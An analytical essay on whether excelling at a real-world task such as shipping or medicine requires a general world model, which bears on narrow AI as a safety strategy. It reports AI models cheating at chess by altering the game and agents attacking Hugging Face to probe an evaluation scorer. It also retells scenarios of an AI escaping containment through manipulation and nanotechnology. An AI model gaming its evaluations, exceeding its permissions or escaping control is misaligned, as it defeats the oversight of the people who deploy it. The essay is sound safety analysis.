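# Does Excelling at a Real-World Task Require a Model of the Whole World?

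## What counts as a domain, a model and the whole world

An AI system that makes plans in the real world has to predict the effects of its actions. Some writers on AI risk argue that the effects of any such plan spread very far, through physical processes, other people and the institutions they run. They conclude that a strong enough planner must have a general understanding of all of these, however modest its job. Others reply that skilled planners, human and artificial, succeed by ignoring almost everything. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Domain", "model" and "the whole world" each have more than one meaning, and the argument is obvious under some of these meanings and absurd under others.

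The answer matters for safety because one proposal for controlling a powerful AI is to make it excellent at one subject, such as medicine or engineering, and leave it ignorant of the rest. That proposal fails if excelling at medicine requires a model of everything, because a system that outperforms every doctor would then also understand hospital budgets, computer security and the people who could switch it off.

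In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) sets out a version of the proposal for Microsoft AI, which he leads. He wants superintelligences (systems far beyond human performance) that each serve a particular domain, with medicine as his leading case. As evidence, he cites a diagnostic system that reached 85% on the case puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he puts the human ceiling at about 20%. This is evidence of skill, but he says little about whether such a system would stay within medicine as it improved, beyond stating that a more focused design poses less severe problems of alignment (giving a system acceptable aims) and containment (keeping it within bounds).

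*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that developers can restrict a system's intelligence to a narrow range, for example by training it on limited data for one task, and that people might then operate it safely if its limits make loss of control unlikely enough. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, write that a narrow system may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to understand and verify. They add that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, which a narrow tool would lack. These arguments assume that a system can be narrow and still very good at its task.

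### Domains and planners

A domain is a class of tasks together with the facts and actions that people normally count as belonging to it, so its boundary is a convention. The domain of driving includes roads, other vehicles and the weather, and its actions are steering, accelerating and braking. *Real-world domain*, a page on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, gives the example of a robotic driver. The driver handles deer, burst tyres and poor sensors by steering and changing speed, so it stays within the domain of driving. If it instead ran a hedge fund and hired a human chauffeur with the profits, the only domain wide enough to include its options would be all of reality.

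Games make the contrast sharper. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, uses "logical chess" for the game as its rules define it. The universe shrinks to a board and two players, and the rules are unbreakable laws of physics. Chess between two people in a room is another matter. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists further ways to win there: choose a move that this particular opponent is likely to misread, annoy him, bribe the referee, switch pieces while he looks away. (A rich domain, in Yudkowsky's sense, is roughly one whose strategies people cannot search exhaustively and whose outcomes they cannot confidently bound.)

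A fact from outside a domain can help a system choose among the domain's ordinary actions, or it can be useful only to a system that can act in other ways. For example, knowing the opponent's psychology helps a player choose among legal moves, but knowing the referee's finances helps only a player who can do something other than move pieces.

Some facts outside a domain are useful to nobody working in it. Yudkowsky says that only logical tic-tac-toe is indisputably narrow, because everything in the real universe interacts. For example, a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. But according to the Arbital page, this pull seems impossible to exploit, since an AI presumably could not isolate any effect of it that it could control. So even though everything interacts, it doesn't follow that knowing everything would improve anyone's chess.

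A planner is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on an outcome. A chess program that compares the positions its moves could lead to is a planner, and so is a program that schedules operating theatres. A program that only predicts the shape of a protein is not a planner, because it doesn't choose actions. The distinction matters because programs that only predict appear later as counterexamples.

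### What a world model contains

A world model is information in a system that lets the system predict how its surroundings change, including in response to its own actions. In the notation of *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), such a model estimates p(o′ | h, a), the probability of the next observation o′ given the history h and an action a. A policy, written π(a | h, g), gives the probability of each action given the history and a goal g. A planner can use the model to choose an action by predicting what would probably follow each candidate, scoring the results against the goal and taking the best. Many industrial controllers do this repeatedly, planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first, observing the result and planning again.

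This definition doesn't require a model to be complete, and researchers who use the term say so. Zhu's example is a mathematical model of the atmosphere, which captures what matters for forecasting weather and leaves out the rest. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, describes a world model as predicting the "task-relevant aspects" of an environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also says the goal is not to reproduce the world exhaustively. "World" in "world model" means something like "surroundings", so showing that an agent has a world model is not by itself evidence that it models the whole world.

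World models differ in breadth and in detail, and a model can have one without the other. A tide table for one harbour is narrow but detailed. Someone who reads the newspaper regularly has a broad model, but knows only a little about each subject, such as wars, interest rates and football.

Models also differ in whether they can be consulted directly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls a model explicit if one can query it ("what happens if I turn left?") and implicit if the predictive structure sits inside the policy and shapes behaviour without a separate simulator to query. A cyclist leaning into a bend has an implicit model of balance that most cyclists could not write down. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a way to recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy and its goals. The absence of a separate simulator therefore does not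 show that a system models nothing.

"The whole world" is also ambiguous. It can mean every topic, so that the system has some usable knowledge of chemistry, courtship, contract law and so on, or it can mean every object in detail. No one defends the claim in the second sense. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong essay that takes about as hard a line on narrow AI as anyone, says outright that an agent must operate in a world larger than can fit in its mind, not least because the mind is part of the world. According to the essay, the agent can cope because the world has regularities, which it can summarise compactly and use to work out particulars when needed. So the open question is whether the model must cover every topic.

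### Three versions of the claim, and the opposing view

With those senses fixed, the whole-world claim comes in three strengths.

- The weak version: in any real-world domain, some facts from outside the domain would improve the best plan.
- The graded version: the stronger the planner, the more outside facts are worth modelling, with no ceiling short of the whole world.
- The strong version: top performance in a real-world domain is impossible without a general model of physics, people and institutions.

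The selective-modelling view is that skilled planners represent only the few outside facts that change their decisions, and lose little by ignoring the rest. The statistician Leonard Savage called a decision problem simplified in this way a "small world". This view conflicts with the graded and strong versions but is compatible with the weak one.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a program routes a hospital's blood deliveries, and its domain consists of vans, roads and usual traffic. Once a week, a football match jams the road past the stadium, and the normal 30-minute trip takes 50 minutes. A detour takes 35. Given the fixture list, the program saves 15 minutes a week, so an outside fact has improved the best plan and the weak version holds. But the program needed only a list of dates and the name of a road. A program with a detailed model of football, crowds and the club's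 finances would take the same detour and arrive at the same time. Many examples like this, each with its own useful outside fact, would still not support the strong version.

The same program can illustrate the graded version. Suppose the fixture list is the most useful outside fact, and each further fact is worth half as much as the one before. If tracking a fact takes effort equivalent to one minute a week, the program should stop after four facts, which save about 28 minutes. A stronger program that can track a fact with a tenth of the effort should go on to eight, which save just under 30. It models twice as many outside facts, as the graded version predicts, but saves only about 6% more time, roughly as the selective-modelling view predicts. Now suppose the values fall more slowly, so that the second fact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter,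 and so on. The weaker program stops at 14 facts, while the stronger one tracks 149 and saves 72% more time. The choice between these two views therefore depends heavily on how fast the value of outside facts falls, which is an empirical question whose answer may differ between domains.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* defends the strong version, holding that there are no domains "in which general intelligence can be" specialised. Its first example is inventing a new field of mathematics, which requires a system to grasp and navigate a set of unfamiliar abstractions. The essay argues that whatever machinery can do this can also invent deception and strategic scheming. It considers engineering even harder to isolate, because the system needs actual knowledge of physical reality as well as the capacity to acquire it. According to the essay, nobody can remove an AI's ability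 to deceive and keep its ability to engineer, any more than they could build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. The essay includes a disclaimer that it does not speak for Yudkowsky or the other researchers whose outlook it tries to explain.

This is a claim about capacity more than about stored knowledge, at least for mathematics. A system might hold no facts about people today and still be able to learn them tomorrow. The blood-delivery example does not bear on that claim, because somebody gave the program its fixture list. A planner that had to discover for itself which outside facts mattered would need some ability to look beyond its domain, and how general that ability must be is one of the harder questions in the dispute. But the step from "can handle new abstractions in mathematics" to "can scheme" is a claim about how minds work, which the essay supports mainly by analogy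 and by appeal to the human case.

Not all writers worried about AI risk assume the strong version everywhere, either. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* considers an AI that is extremely good with material objects and technology but that its designers have kept from modelling minds in any detail. According to the page, such a system could still achieve things of great importance, which would be impossible if top engineering required a general model of people. The page also describes the restriction as very severe, and a commenter doubts that anyone would accept so large a loss of effectiveness for safety.

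By contrast, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialists should outperform generalists. Their main reason is that a system has limited capacity and does worse at its own task if it uses some of that capacity on unrelated ones, so an AI that predicts protein structures should not also fold laundry. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts those structures, and to chess programs far stronger than Magnus Carlsen. Both are good evidence that superhuman skill can be narrow. But both tasks have a fixed form of answer, and neither involves outwitting people outside the rules of a game, so a defender of the strong version can say that neither is a real-world domain in the relevant sense. Goldfeder and colleagues also want some breadth, in the form of systems that learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data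 and use world models to adapt quickly to new tasks. They object to the idea of one system that does everything equally well.

### Training and testing

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from systems that learn from data. Engineers call such a system a "model", which is confusing here because a world model is at most something inside it. The system is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on examples, such as scans labelled with a doctor's diagnosis. They compare its answers with the right ones, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times.

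The developers test whether the system has learned anything beyond those particular scans by trying it on others that they held back from training. The held-back scans usually come from the same hospitals and machines, so this test only shows how well the system handles similar cases. A harder test uses cases unlike the training data, which researchers call out of distribution, such as scans from a different country, scans from a new scanner, or scans of a disease that emerged after training ended. A system can do very well on the easier test by relying on a pattern that holds only in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

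Planners face a special form of the problem because their own actions can take them outside their training data. Zhu describes systems that learn to act by imitating demonstrations, such as recordings of human drivers. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half off the road. When the trained system makes a small error, it ends up in a position the recordings barely cover. It then makes a larger error, and its errors keep growing.

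An advantage of narrow training is that building the tool includes much of the work of making it safe. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, points out that the builder of a narrow tool must specify the task precisely, can inspect the training data for gaps and bias, and can measure the results against known answers. But those measurements cover only the task as specified. If the whole-world claim is right in its graded or strong version, the serious failures will come from cases the builder did not think to collect, where something outside the specification affects the outcome.

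Specialist systems are trained on one domain and generalist systems on many, but a large group falls in between. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are now general ones, and that developers who want a model for a single domain typically fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on that subject. A medical system made this way has also been trained on text about Roman history and home cooking, so its success can't show whether medical data alone would have been enough. The developers' choice of a general model doesn't show that the other text was necessary either, because they also start from one so that it can serve many products.

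## The argument, premise by premise

The argument for the whole-world claim requires four premises to get from the observation that real things affect one another to a conclusion about what a planner has to know.

- Connection: actions in a real-world domain have effects outside it, and outside events affect how those actions turn out.
- Usefulness: some of these connections open better plans or cause plans to fail.
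- Strength: a stronger planner finds and uses more of them.
- Generality: using them takes a general model of physics, people and institutions.

Connection alone supports none of the three versions of the claim. Connection and usefulness together give the weak version, that some outside facts would improve the best plan. Adding strength gives the graded version, provided that there are always more facts worth modelling. The strong version also needs generality.

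A program that routes container ships between Asia and Europe, for example, has a domain of ships, ports, distances, fuel and schedules. It chooses each ship's route, speed and order of port calls to deliver the containers as cheaply as possible. Along the way, the ships face storms, dock strikes, canal tolls and sanctions.

### Connection and rich domains

The connection premise holds for the shipping program. A late ship leaves cranes idle and lorries waiting, and a strike at one port fills the yards at the next. Yudkowsky uses the idea of a rich domain to describe how such connections make a clever planner hard to predict.

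In his full definition, a domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. First, its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to find all the best ones. Second, its known mechanics don't let us easily set absolute bounds on what can happen or on which goals a strategy could reach. Logical chess meets the first condition, since nobody can search every possible game, but it does badly on the second. For example, we can prove from the rules that a player left with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however clever he is. But if he is in a room with a referee and an opponent who might take a bribe, the proof no longer shows that he can't win.

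Yudkowsky's rough ordering of examples, from lowest to highest, is logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go because the rules of the game don't limit what can happen in the room where people play it.

According to Arbital, almost all real-world problems occupy rich domains, or could do so for all we know, because most things in the real world interact with many others. Since "almost all" and "could" are vague, the page adds a more definite statement. It concerns any superintelligence whose options are more complicated than those of a system that only reports whether mathematical statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. People should assign at least a 1/3 probability to such a superintelligence being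 "cognitively uncontainable", which means roughly that they can't foresee all the strategies it might use. (One online copy has lost the fraction bar and gives the probability as 13.)

This is much weaker than the whole-world claim. It concerns what people can rule out, so a domain could count as rich merely because nobody understands it well. And a chance of "at least 1/3" is high enough to worry an engineer, but the system could still be containable more often than not. Yudkowsky argues that designers should be slow to call any domain narrow, because a system smarter than they are might find the tiniest loophole in their reasoning. That seems a sensible rule for safety work, but it doesn't establish how much of the world a shipping program must model to be the best at routing ships.

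### Which connections a planner can use

On the same page, the main support for usefulness is a list of ways to win a game of chess against a person. Besides the tricks already mentioned, such as bribing the referee, a player could try to cause a memory error in the opponent, promise to let the opponent win future games, bribe him with candy, drug him, shoot him, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The most elaborate suggestion is to make some badly designed circuits act as a radio, connect to a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent on the Internet, which then uses molecular nanotechnology to make the universe look as if the player had won. The last suggestion is to achieve the purpose of winning in some entirely different way.

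The list shows that a game between people has many outcomes that a chess book leaves out, but most entries require very little knowledge. A seven-year-old can offer candy to an opponent, and switching two pieces while the opponent looks away doesn't require a theory of human attention. Only the radio plan needs anything like a general model of physics, people and institutions, and nobody knows whether it would work.

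The entries also depend on what counts as winning. A bribe helps if the goal is an official record of victory, but not if the goal is to find the strongest legal moves. Similarly, falsifying the accounts would help the shipping program only if its designers had told it to reduce recorded costs and nothing else.

Ordinary cases make a better argument for usefulness, because they show how facts that aren't about ships can change the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the canal toll is $600,000 and that sailing round Africa costs an extra $750,000 in fuel and time. The program uses the canal. If the toll rises by $200,000, the longer route becomes $50,000 cheaper, and a program without that information wastes $50,000 on every voyage. Or suppose that dockers at the destination strike for five days and each day of waiting costs $60,000. Diverting to a neighbouring port and sending the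 containers on by lorry costs $120,000, so timely news of the strike saves $180,000.

If the toll had risen by only $100,000, the canal would still have been the cheaper route, so the news would not have changed the choice. In decision theory, its value of information for that choice would have been zero.

Yudkowsky's own exception, the pebble that pulls on the Moon to no useful effect, shows that a connection between two things need not be useful. Large effects can be useless too. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can grow until it changes the weather weeks later. The wake of a container ship may therefore affect where a storm forms next month. But nobody can calculate which wake would send the storm elsewhere, so the program can't use the effect to choose between courses.

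Considering an effect can improve a plan only if the planner can predict how the effect would differ between the available actions, and if that difference matters to the outcome. For an outside event such as a strike, the planner has to learn of it early enough to choose a different action.

Yudkowsky doesn't think designers should rely on such exceptions. According to Arbital, anyone who builds an agent because they believe they have found one is violating the Omni Test, which asks whether a design would remain safe if the AI suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. The page does describe one line of research that aims to create exceptions on purpose, using Oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. Researchers would restrict an Oracle's options so drastically that its domain became narrow even from the Oracle's point of view, and they would have to know that they had succeeded.

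So connection is close to certain, but usefulness has to be checked in each domain. Usefulness is easy to show for shipping, and similar examples are not hard to find for farming, surgery or running a school. The weak version of the claim is probably true of nearly every job people would give a planner.

### What greater strength adds

A simple routing program might read the current toll from a table. A better one might learn that a canal fed by a lake restricts traffic in dry years, and start tracking rainfall. An even better one might read reports of union ballots and move its bookings before a strike begins. Each improvement uses facts less directly related to routing, as the strength premise predicts.

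Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a strong intelligence could work out from very little data. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes about four million binary digits over six weeks. More batches arrive at ten-year intervals. Scientists discover that the digits are images of objects in an unfamiliar kind of space and gradually infer its physics.

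Millennia later, the images show creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans guess at the creatures' psychology, pretend to be stupid and talk them into granting Internet access. They then persuade an unsuspecting stranger to mix vials that arrive in the post, and the contents assemble themselves into molecular machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the creatures, who never suspect anything. The humans stand for a superintelligent AI, and the creatures for the people who built it.

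Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. If he's right, training a strong system on narrow data won't keep the system narrow. A shipping program that received only port records might infer from the pattern of delays that weekends, trade unions and governments exist.

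In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that deductions need observations that isolate one variable at a time, and that no amount of intelligence can replace such observations. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. Averaging over more videos may not remove the breeze's effect, because the apples themselves alter the flow of air and could produce a slight pull that looks like gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a specially built balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

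The reply rebuts a slightly stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, because titotal takes him to mean that the system would judge the right theory likely. But planning depends on the stronger claim, because a planner with a thousand hypotheses about gravity, or about dockers, needs to know which to act on. Still, titotal accepts that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the example. A shipping program with access to newspapers could read about trade unions instead of having to infer that they exist.

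The story also shows what a strong intelligence could learn, but little about what it would gain from learning it. The humans have half a billion years to study the images and a whole universe to gain. A planner with a few days to route a ship has much less reason to be so thorough.

A better reason to expect stronger planners to need a model of more of the world is that their own actions change it. A program that directs one ship can treat the canal toll as fixed. But if it directs a third of the canal's traffic and sends all of it round Africa when the toll goes up, the canal authority might cut the toll, or a government might step in. If it diverts forty ships from a port on strike to the port next door, the second port fills up and its dockers may walk out too. To choose well, the program has to predict how an authority or a union would respond, and it can't do that from a list of current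 prices.

But a stronger planner might also need fewer outside facts. It could find a schedule with enough slack to work whether or not the dockers strike, so it would not need to forecast the strike.

### Whether outside facts take a general model

Ships are rerouted because of storms, strikes, tolls and sanctions, whose causes range across physics, human behavior and institutions. But the facts that change a ship's route are much simpler than their causes, so shipping is a weaker example of a task that requires a general world model than it first appears.

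| Outside event | What the program needs to know | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Expected wave heights along the route | The physics of the atmosphere and ocean |
| Dock strike | Which port, and on which dates | Pay, grievances, the union's funds, the employer's patience |
| Canal toll | The price for this ship on this date | The canal authority's budget, rainfall, diplomacy |
| Sanctions | Whether a cargo, owner or port is on a list | Foreign policy, law, hidden ownership |

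A program that receives the middle column can choose a good route without any of the right-hand column, because meteorologists, journalists and lawyers have already done that modelling. This works well until something happens that the four feeds don't cover, such as a ship running aground and blocking the canal, or an insurer no longer insuring vessels that call at a certain port. A person running the routing desk would hear the news and see what it meant for the ships, but the program wouldn't.

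The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "isotropy" to mean that anything a thinker knows might bear on any question. This doesn't imply that a thinker must represent everything in advance. Any book in a library might be the one a reader needs next, but the reader can manage with a catalogue and time to fetch the book. Similarly, the shipping program could look up marine insurance on the day an insurer withdraws its cover.

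Defenders of the strong version have a point about the catalogue, because recognising relevance in subjects that nobody listed beforehand looks like a fairly general ability. Isotropy is therefore a much stronger reason to expect a top planner to have broad access and judgement than to expect it to have a detailed model of everything. People can also supply the judgement themselves by adding a fifth feed when they see the need, although this is somewhat slower.

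Some systems exploit outside facts without modelling them. Yudkowsky mentions an old experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs at random and keeps those that score best. The task was to produce a circuit that kept time, and the algorithm found one in which the transistors formed a radio. It needed no theory of radio waves because it could test many circuits. Trial and error requires being able to fail many times without serious harm. A shipping company can't learn sanctions law by having its ships seized, so a planner that has to be right the first time has a greater need for a model.

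Yudkowsky doesn't think every hard task requires a general mind. He thinks a system might be able to prove a theorem slightly beyond what humans can prove by memorising a huge number of shallow patterns and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He considers science more dangerous, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to tell them apart.

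Even so, much of Yudkowsky's worry is about how similar one ability is to another. He also uses the example of red and blue cars, but to argue that a system built to drive one could drive the other with almost no change. This differs from the generality premise. It implies that people could easily adapt a system built for science to other purposes, or that the system might gain other abilities by accident, whether or not the science required them. If he is right about this, narrow systems could be unsafe even if the strong version is false.

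Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated these questions with Yudkowsky, sees modelling the real world as a matter of degree. At one end are physics equations that are hardly distinguishable from mathematics, and at the other are humans moving about in physical bodies. He thinks a system could learn to reason a little about its effects on the world without learning to reason a lot about them, perhaps depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thinks the amount of such reasoning matters less than the machinery behind it. He compares this to asking people in the 16th century for an mRNA vaccine. Making one would be hardly easier than making a hundred, because almost all the difficulty lies in making the first.

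The generality premise depends heavily on whether learning one outside subject makes the others much easier to learn. If most of the difficulty lies in the first subject, as with vaccines, a shipping program that learned to anticipate strikes could soon anticipate elections and lawsuits as well. If each subject has to be learned largely from scratch, a planner will learn only those that improve its work enough to justify the effort. The vaccine comparison illustrates the first possibility but is not evidence that planners learn that way.

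### AI systems that stepped outside the task

Some AI systems have behaved rather like the players on the chess list. In an experiment reported by Fortune (2025), Palisade Research told several AI models to try to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The models entered their moves through a computer system that gave them access to more than the board. Many of them cheated, either by using Stockfish to choose their moves or by altering the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did so quickly. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

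*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the research nonprofit METR, describes a more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

Both cases are good evidence for usefulness, because the systems looked for a better score outside the task as its designers conceived it, and a better score, or the prospect of one, was there. The cases are much weaker evidence for generality, because the systems had already been trained on text about a vast range of subjects, including how computers work. They used that breadth, but this doesn't show that winning at chess requires it, since Stockfish was the better player and had no information about anything except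 chess.

The systems also had little chance of succeeding by legitimate means. The chess models faced a far stronger opponent, and some of the cybersecurity problems were impossible, as Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes. When a system can't succeed as intended, even a clumsy workaround improves its expected score. A model that could beat Stockfish with legal moves would have had less to gain from altering the game. In that respect, the chess result fits poorly with the strength premise, because the models' weakness at chess was part of what made the outside options attractive.

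A defender can answer that Stockfish acted only on the chessboard because legal moves were the only actions it could choose, and that a useful real-world planner can't be so confined. The shipping program does need to book berths, send messages and spend money, but it could do all of this through a fixed set of forms, with people handling anything the forms don't cover. To find out how much worse it would perform this way, someone would have to compare it with a generalist on the same routes, with the same information about storms, strikes, tolls and sanctions.

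## What theorems about agents and world models prove

A theorem can test part of the generality premise without such a comparison, by establishing what information any agent must contain if it performs well enough, whatever its design or training. An agent here is any system that acts on its surroundings, including planners and thermostats. Several theorems of this kind seem to favour the whole-world claim, but how much they support it depends on how many different goals the agent must be good at achieving.

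### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. If the title were true in a strong sense, an AI that kept a hospital running well would have to be a model of the hospital, perhaps including its suppliers and the ministry that funds it.

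Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than its title claims, even by their own definition of a model. Conant and Ashby meant, roughly, that a regulator behaves like a simplified copy of the system it regulates. But they proved this only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, so a good regulator with redundant parts need not be a model in this sense.

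*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) objects to what Conant and Ashby count as a model. On the paper's reading, their theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a fixed rule, always taking the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model, but the rule could be to take the same action in every state. For example, a heater left on low that happens to keep a cellar at the right temperature all year would count as a model of the cellar, although it has no thermometer and never responds to anything.

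Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, it keeps the system within the desired range forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret the internal states of any such agent as beliefs about its environment, which change consistently as new input arrives. But the beliefs may be trivial, so we can learn almost nothing from the theorem about how much a good regulator knows. The heater's only belief might be an unchanging one that the cellar is in one of the conditions the heater can cope with. Trivial models also explain how researchers have built so many simple artificial creatures that do their jobs with no apparent model.

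### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and his co-authors prove a much more demanding result in a paper that also circulates as *General agents contain world models*. They ask whether someone could work out how an agent's environment behaves by observing only the agent's choices.

In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, such as the positions of a robot in a building. The agent chooses an action in each state, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A complete list of these probabilities is enough to simulate the environment. In the theorem, a world model is an approximate version of this list. Even with 20 states and 5 actions, the list has 2,000 entries. The agent always sees which state it is in, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state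 to any other.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. A robot that usually picks the better alternative must have some information about how likely each one is to work.

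The theorem allows the agent to fall short of the best possible agent by up to a fixed fraction, called its failure rate, δ. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth n.

The proof uses either-or goals as bets. For example, a hospital robot might face a door that opens on 70% of pushes (the numbers are invented). An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two goals. It can turn left, then push the door once on each of ten visits and have it open at most six times. Or it can turn right, do the same, and have the door open more than six times. The robot can't influence the door, so it can only use its first move to pick the more likely result. The probability of at most six openings is 35%, so a good robot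 turns right. If the investigator raises the limit to seven, the probability of staying within it rises to 62%, and the robot turns left.

For a robot that always chooses the more likely result, switching at seven is correct only if the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. A less reliable robot might switch at a slightly wrong point. With δ = 0.4, for example, it could wait until the limit reached eight. More visits give a more precise estimate, and the investigator can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to get a list of transition probabilities from the robot's choices alone.

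Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P = 0.5 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001. So ten times the precision takes about a hundred times the depth. (If δ is very small, the actual error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.) An agent that often fails can still reveal a lot if it can handle longer goals. With δ = 0.9, the bound reaches 0.1 at n = 501.

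The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens one time in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at n = 51 is about 0.006, which is six times the probability itself. An agent that treated the event as impossible would still satisfy the bound. So even an agent that can achieve every moderately long goal in its environment might know nothing about the rare accidents that can ruin a plan, such as a ship blocking a canal.

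Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals. None of the agents met the theorem's condition, because they failed completely at some goals at every depth. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the method can work even when agents fail completely at some goals, at least in an environment this small.

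Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be perfect even though its choices put no limits on any transition probability. It needs to know which action is best but not how good that action is. For example, a robot that always pushes the more reliable of two doors might be choosing between doors that open 90% and 80% of the time, or 2% and 1%. Planning several steps ahead requires better information about the probabilities, because the robot may have to compare one difficult door with three easy ones in a row.

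In the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, the researchers write that there is "no capability without understanding". If understanding means having the kind of model that the main theorem recovers, this claim is too strong, given their own result about immediate outcomes. They also explain the slogan as meaning that an agent needs an accurate model of the task, which is much less than a model of the whole world. They acknowledge that the main theorem shows only that an agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

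### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

When an agent chooses at random, its choices may not reveal what it knows. An agent that tosses a coin at every either-or choice succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but the investigator learns nothing from it. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 1/2. The investigator can then estimate the transition probabilities with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, although the bound is looser than for agents that don't randomise.

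Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. The investigator can ask the robot to choose between a run of visits on which the door always opens and a run on which it never does, instead of counting openings. Suppose the robot prefers seven openings in a row to a single failure, but prefers the single failure to eight openings in a row. If it always chooses the likelier result, the door must open between about 80% and 81% of the time. The agent then has to be good at far fewer goals, and the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. But the goals still have to include bets on every transition the investigator wants to recover.

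The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it covers even an agent that can't tell any state from any other. But the agent has to do very little to achieve the goals. It only needs to know which bet to take. After its first move, it can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the door often enough, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less than quick success. Both conditions are normal for real planners. For example, a shipping company judges its routing program by the arrivals it records and cares a great deal about when they happen.

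In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Goyal and Yadav take another approach to hidden states. (A POMDP is an environment whose state the agent may see only in part.) They assume that the investigator can reset the environment and recreate the agent's history, and so can question the agent repeatedly from the same position. Under this assumption, any agent that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must contain a predictive model of what it will observe. The resets can be approximate, which adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of trials. Because developers can reset a simulator but not a real event such as a dock strike, the result mainly concerns what people could find out about an agent in testing.

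### How much a single goal reveals

All of these results require an agent that is good at a large family of goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) instead consider an agent that pursues a single goal perfectly. Each state has a reward, and the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. They ask how much someone who knew nothing about the environment would learn about it from finding out which policy is best.

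Their answer is n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities.

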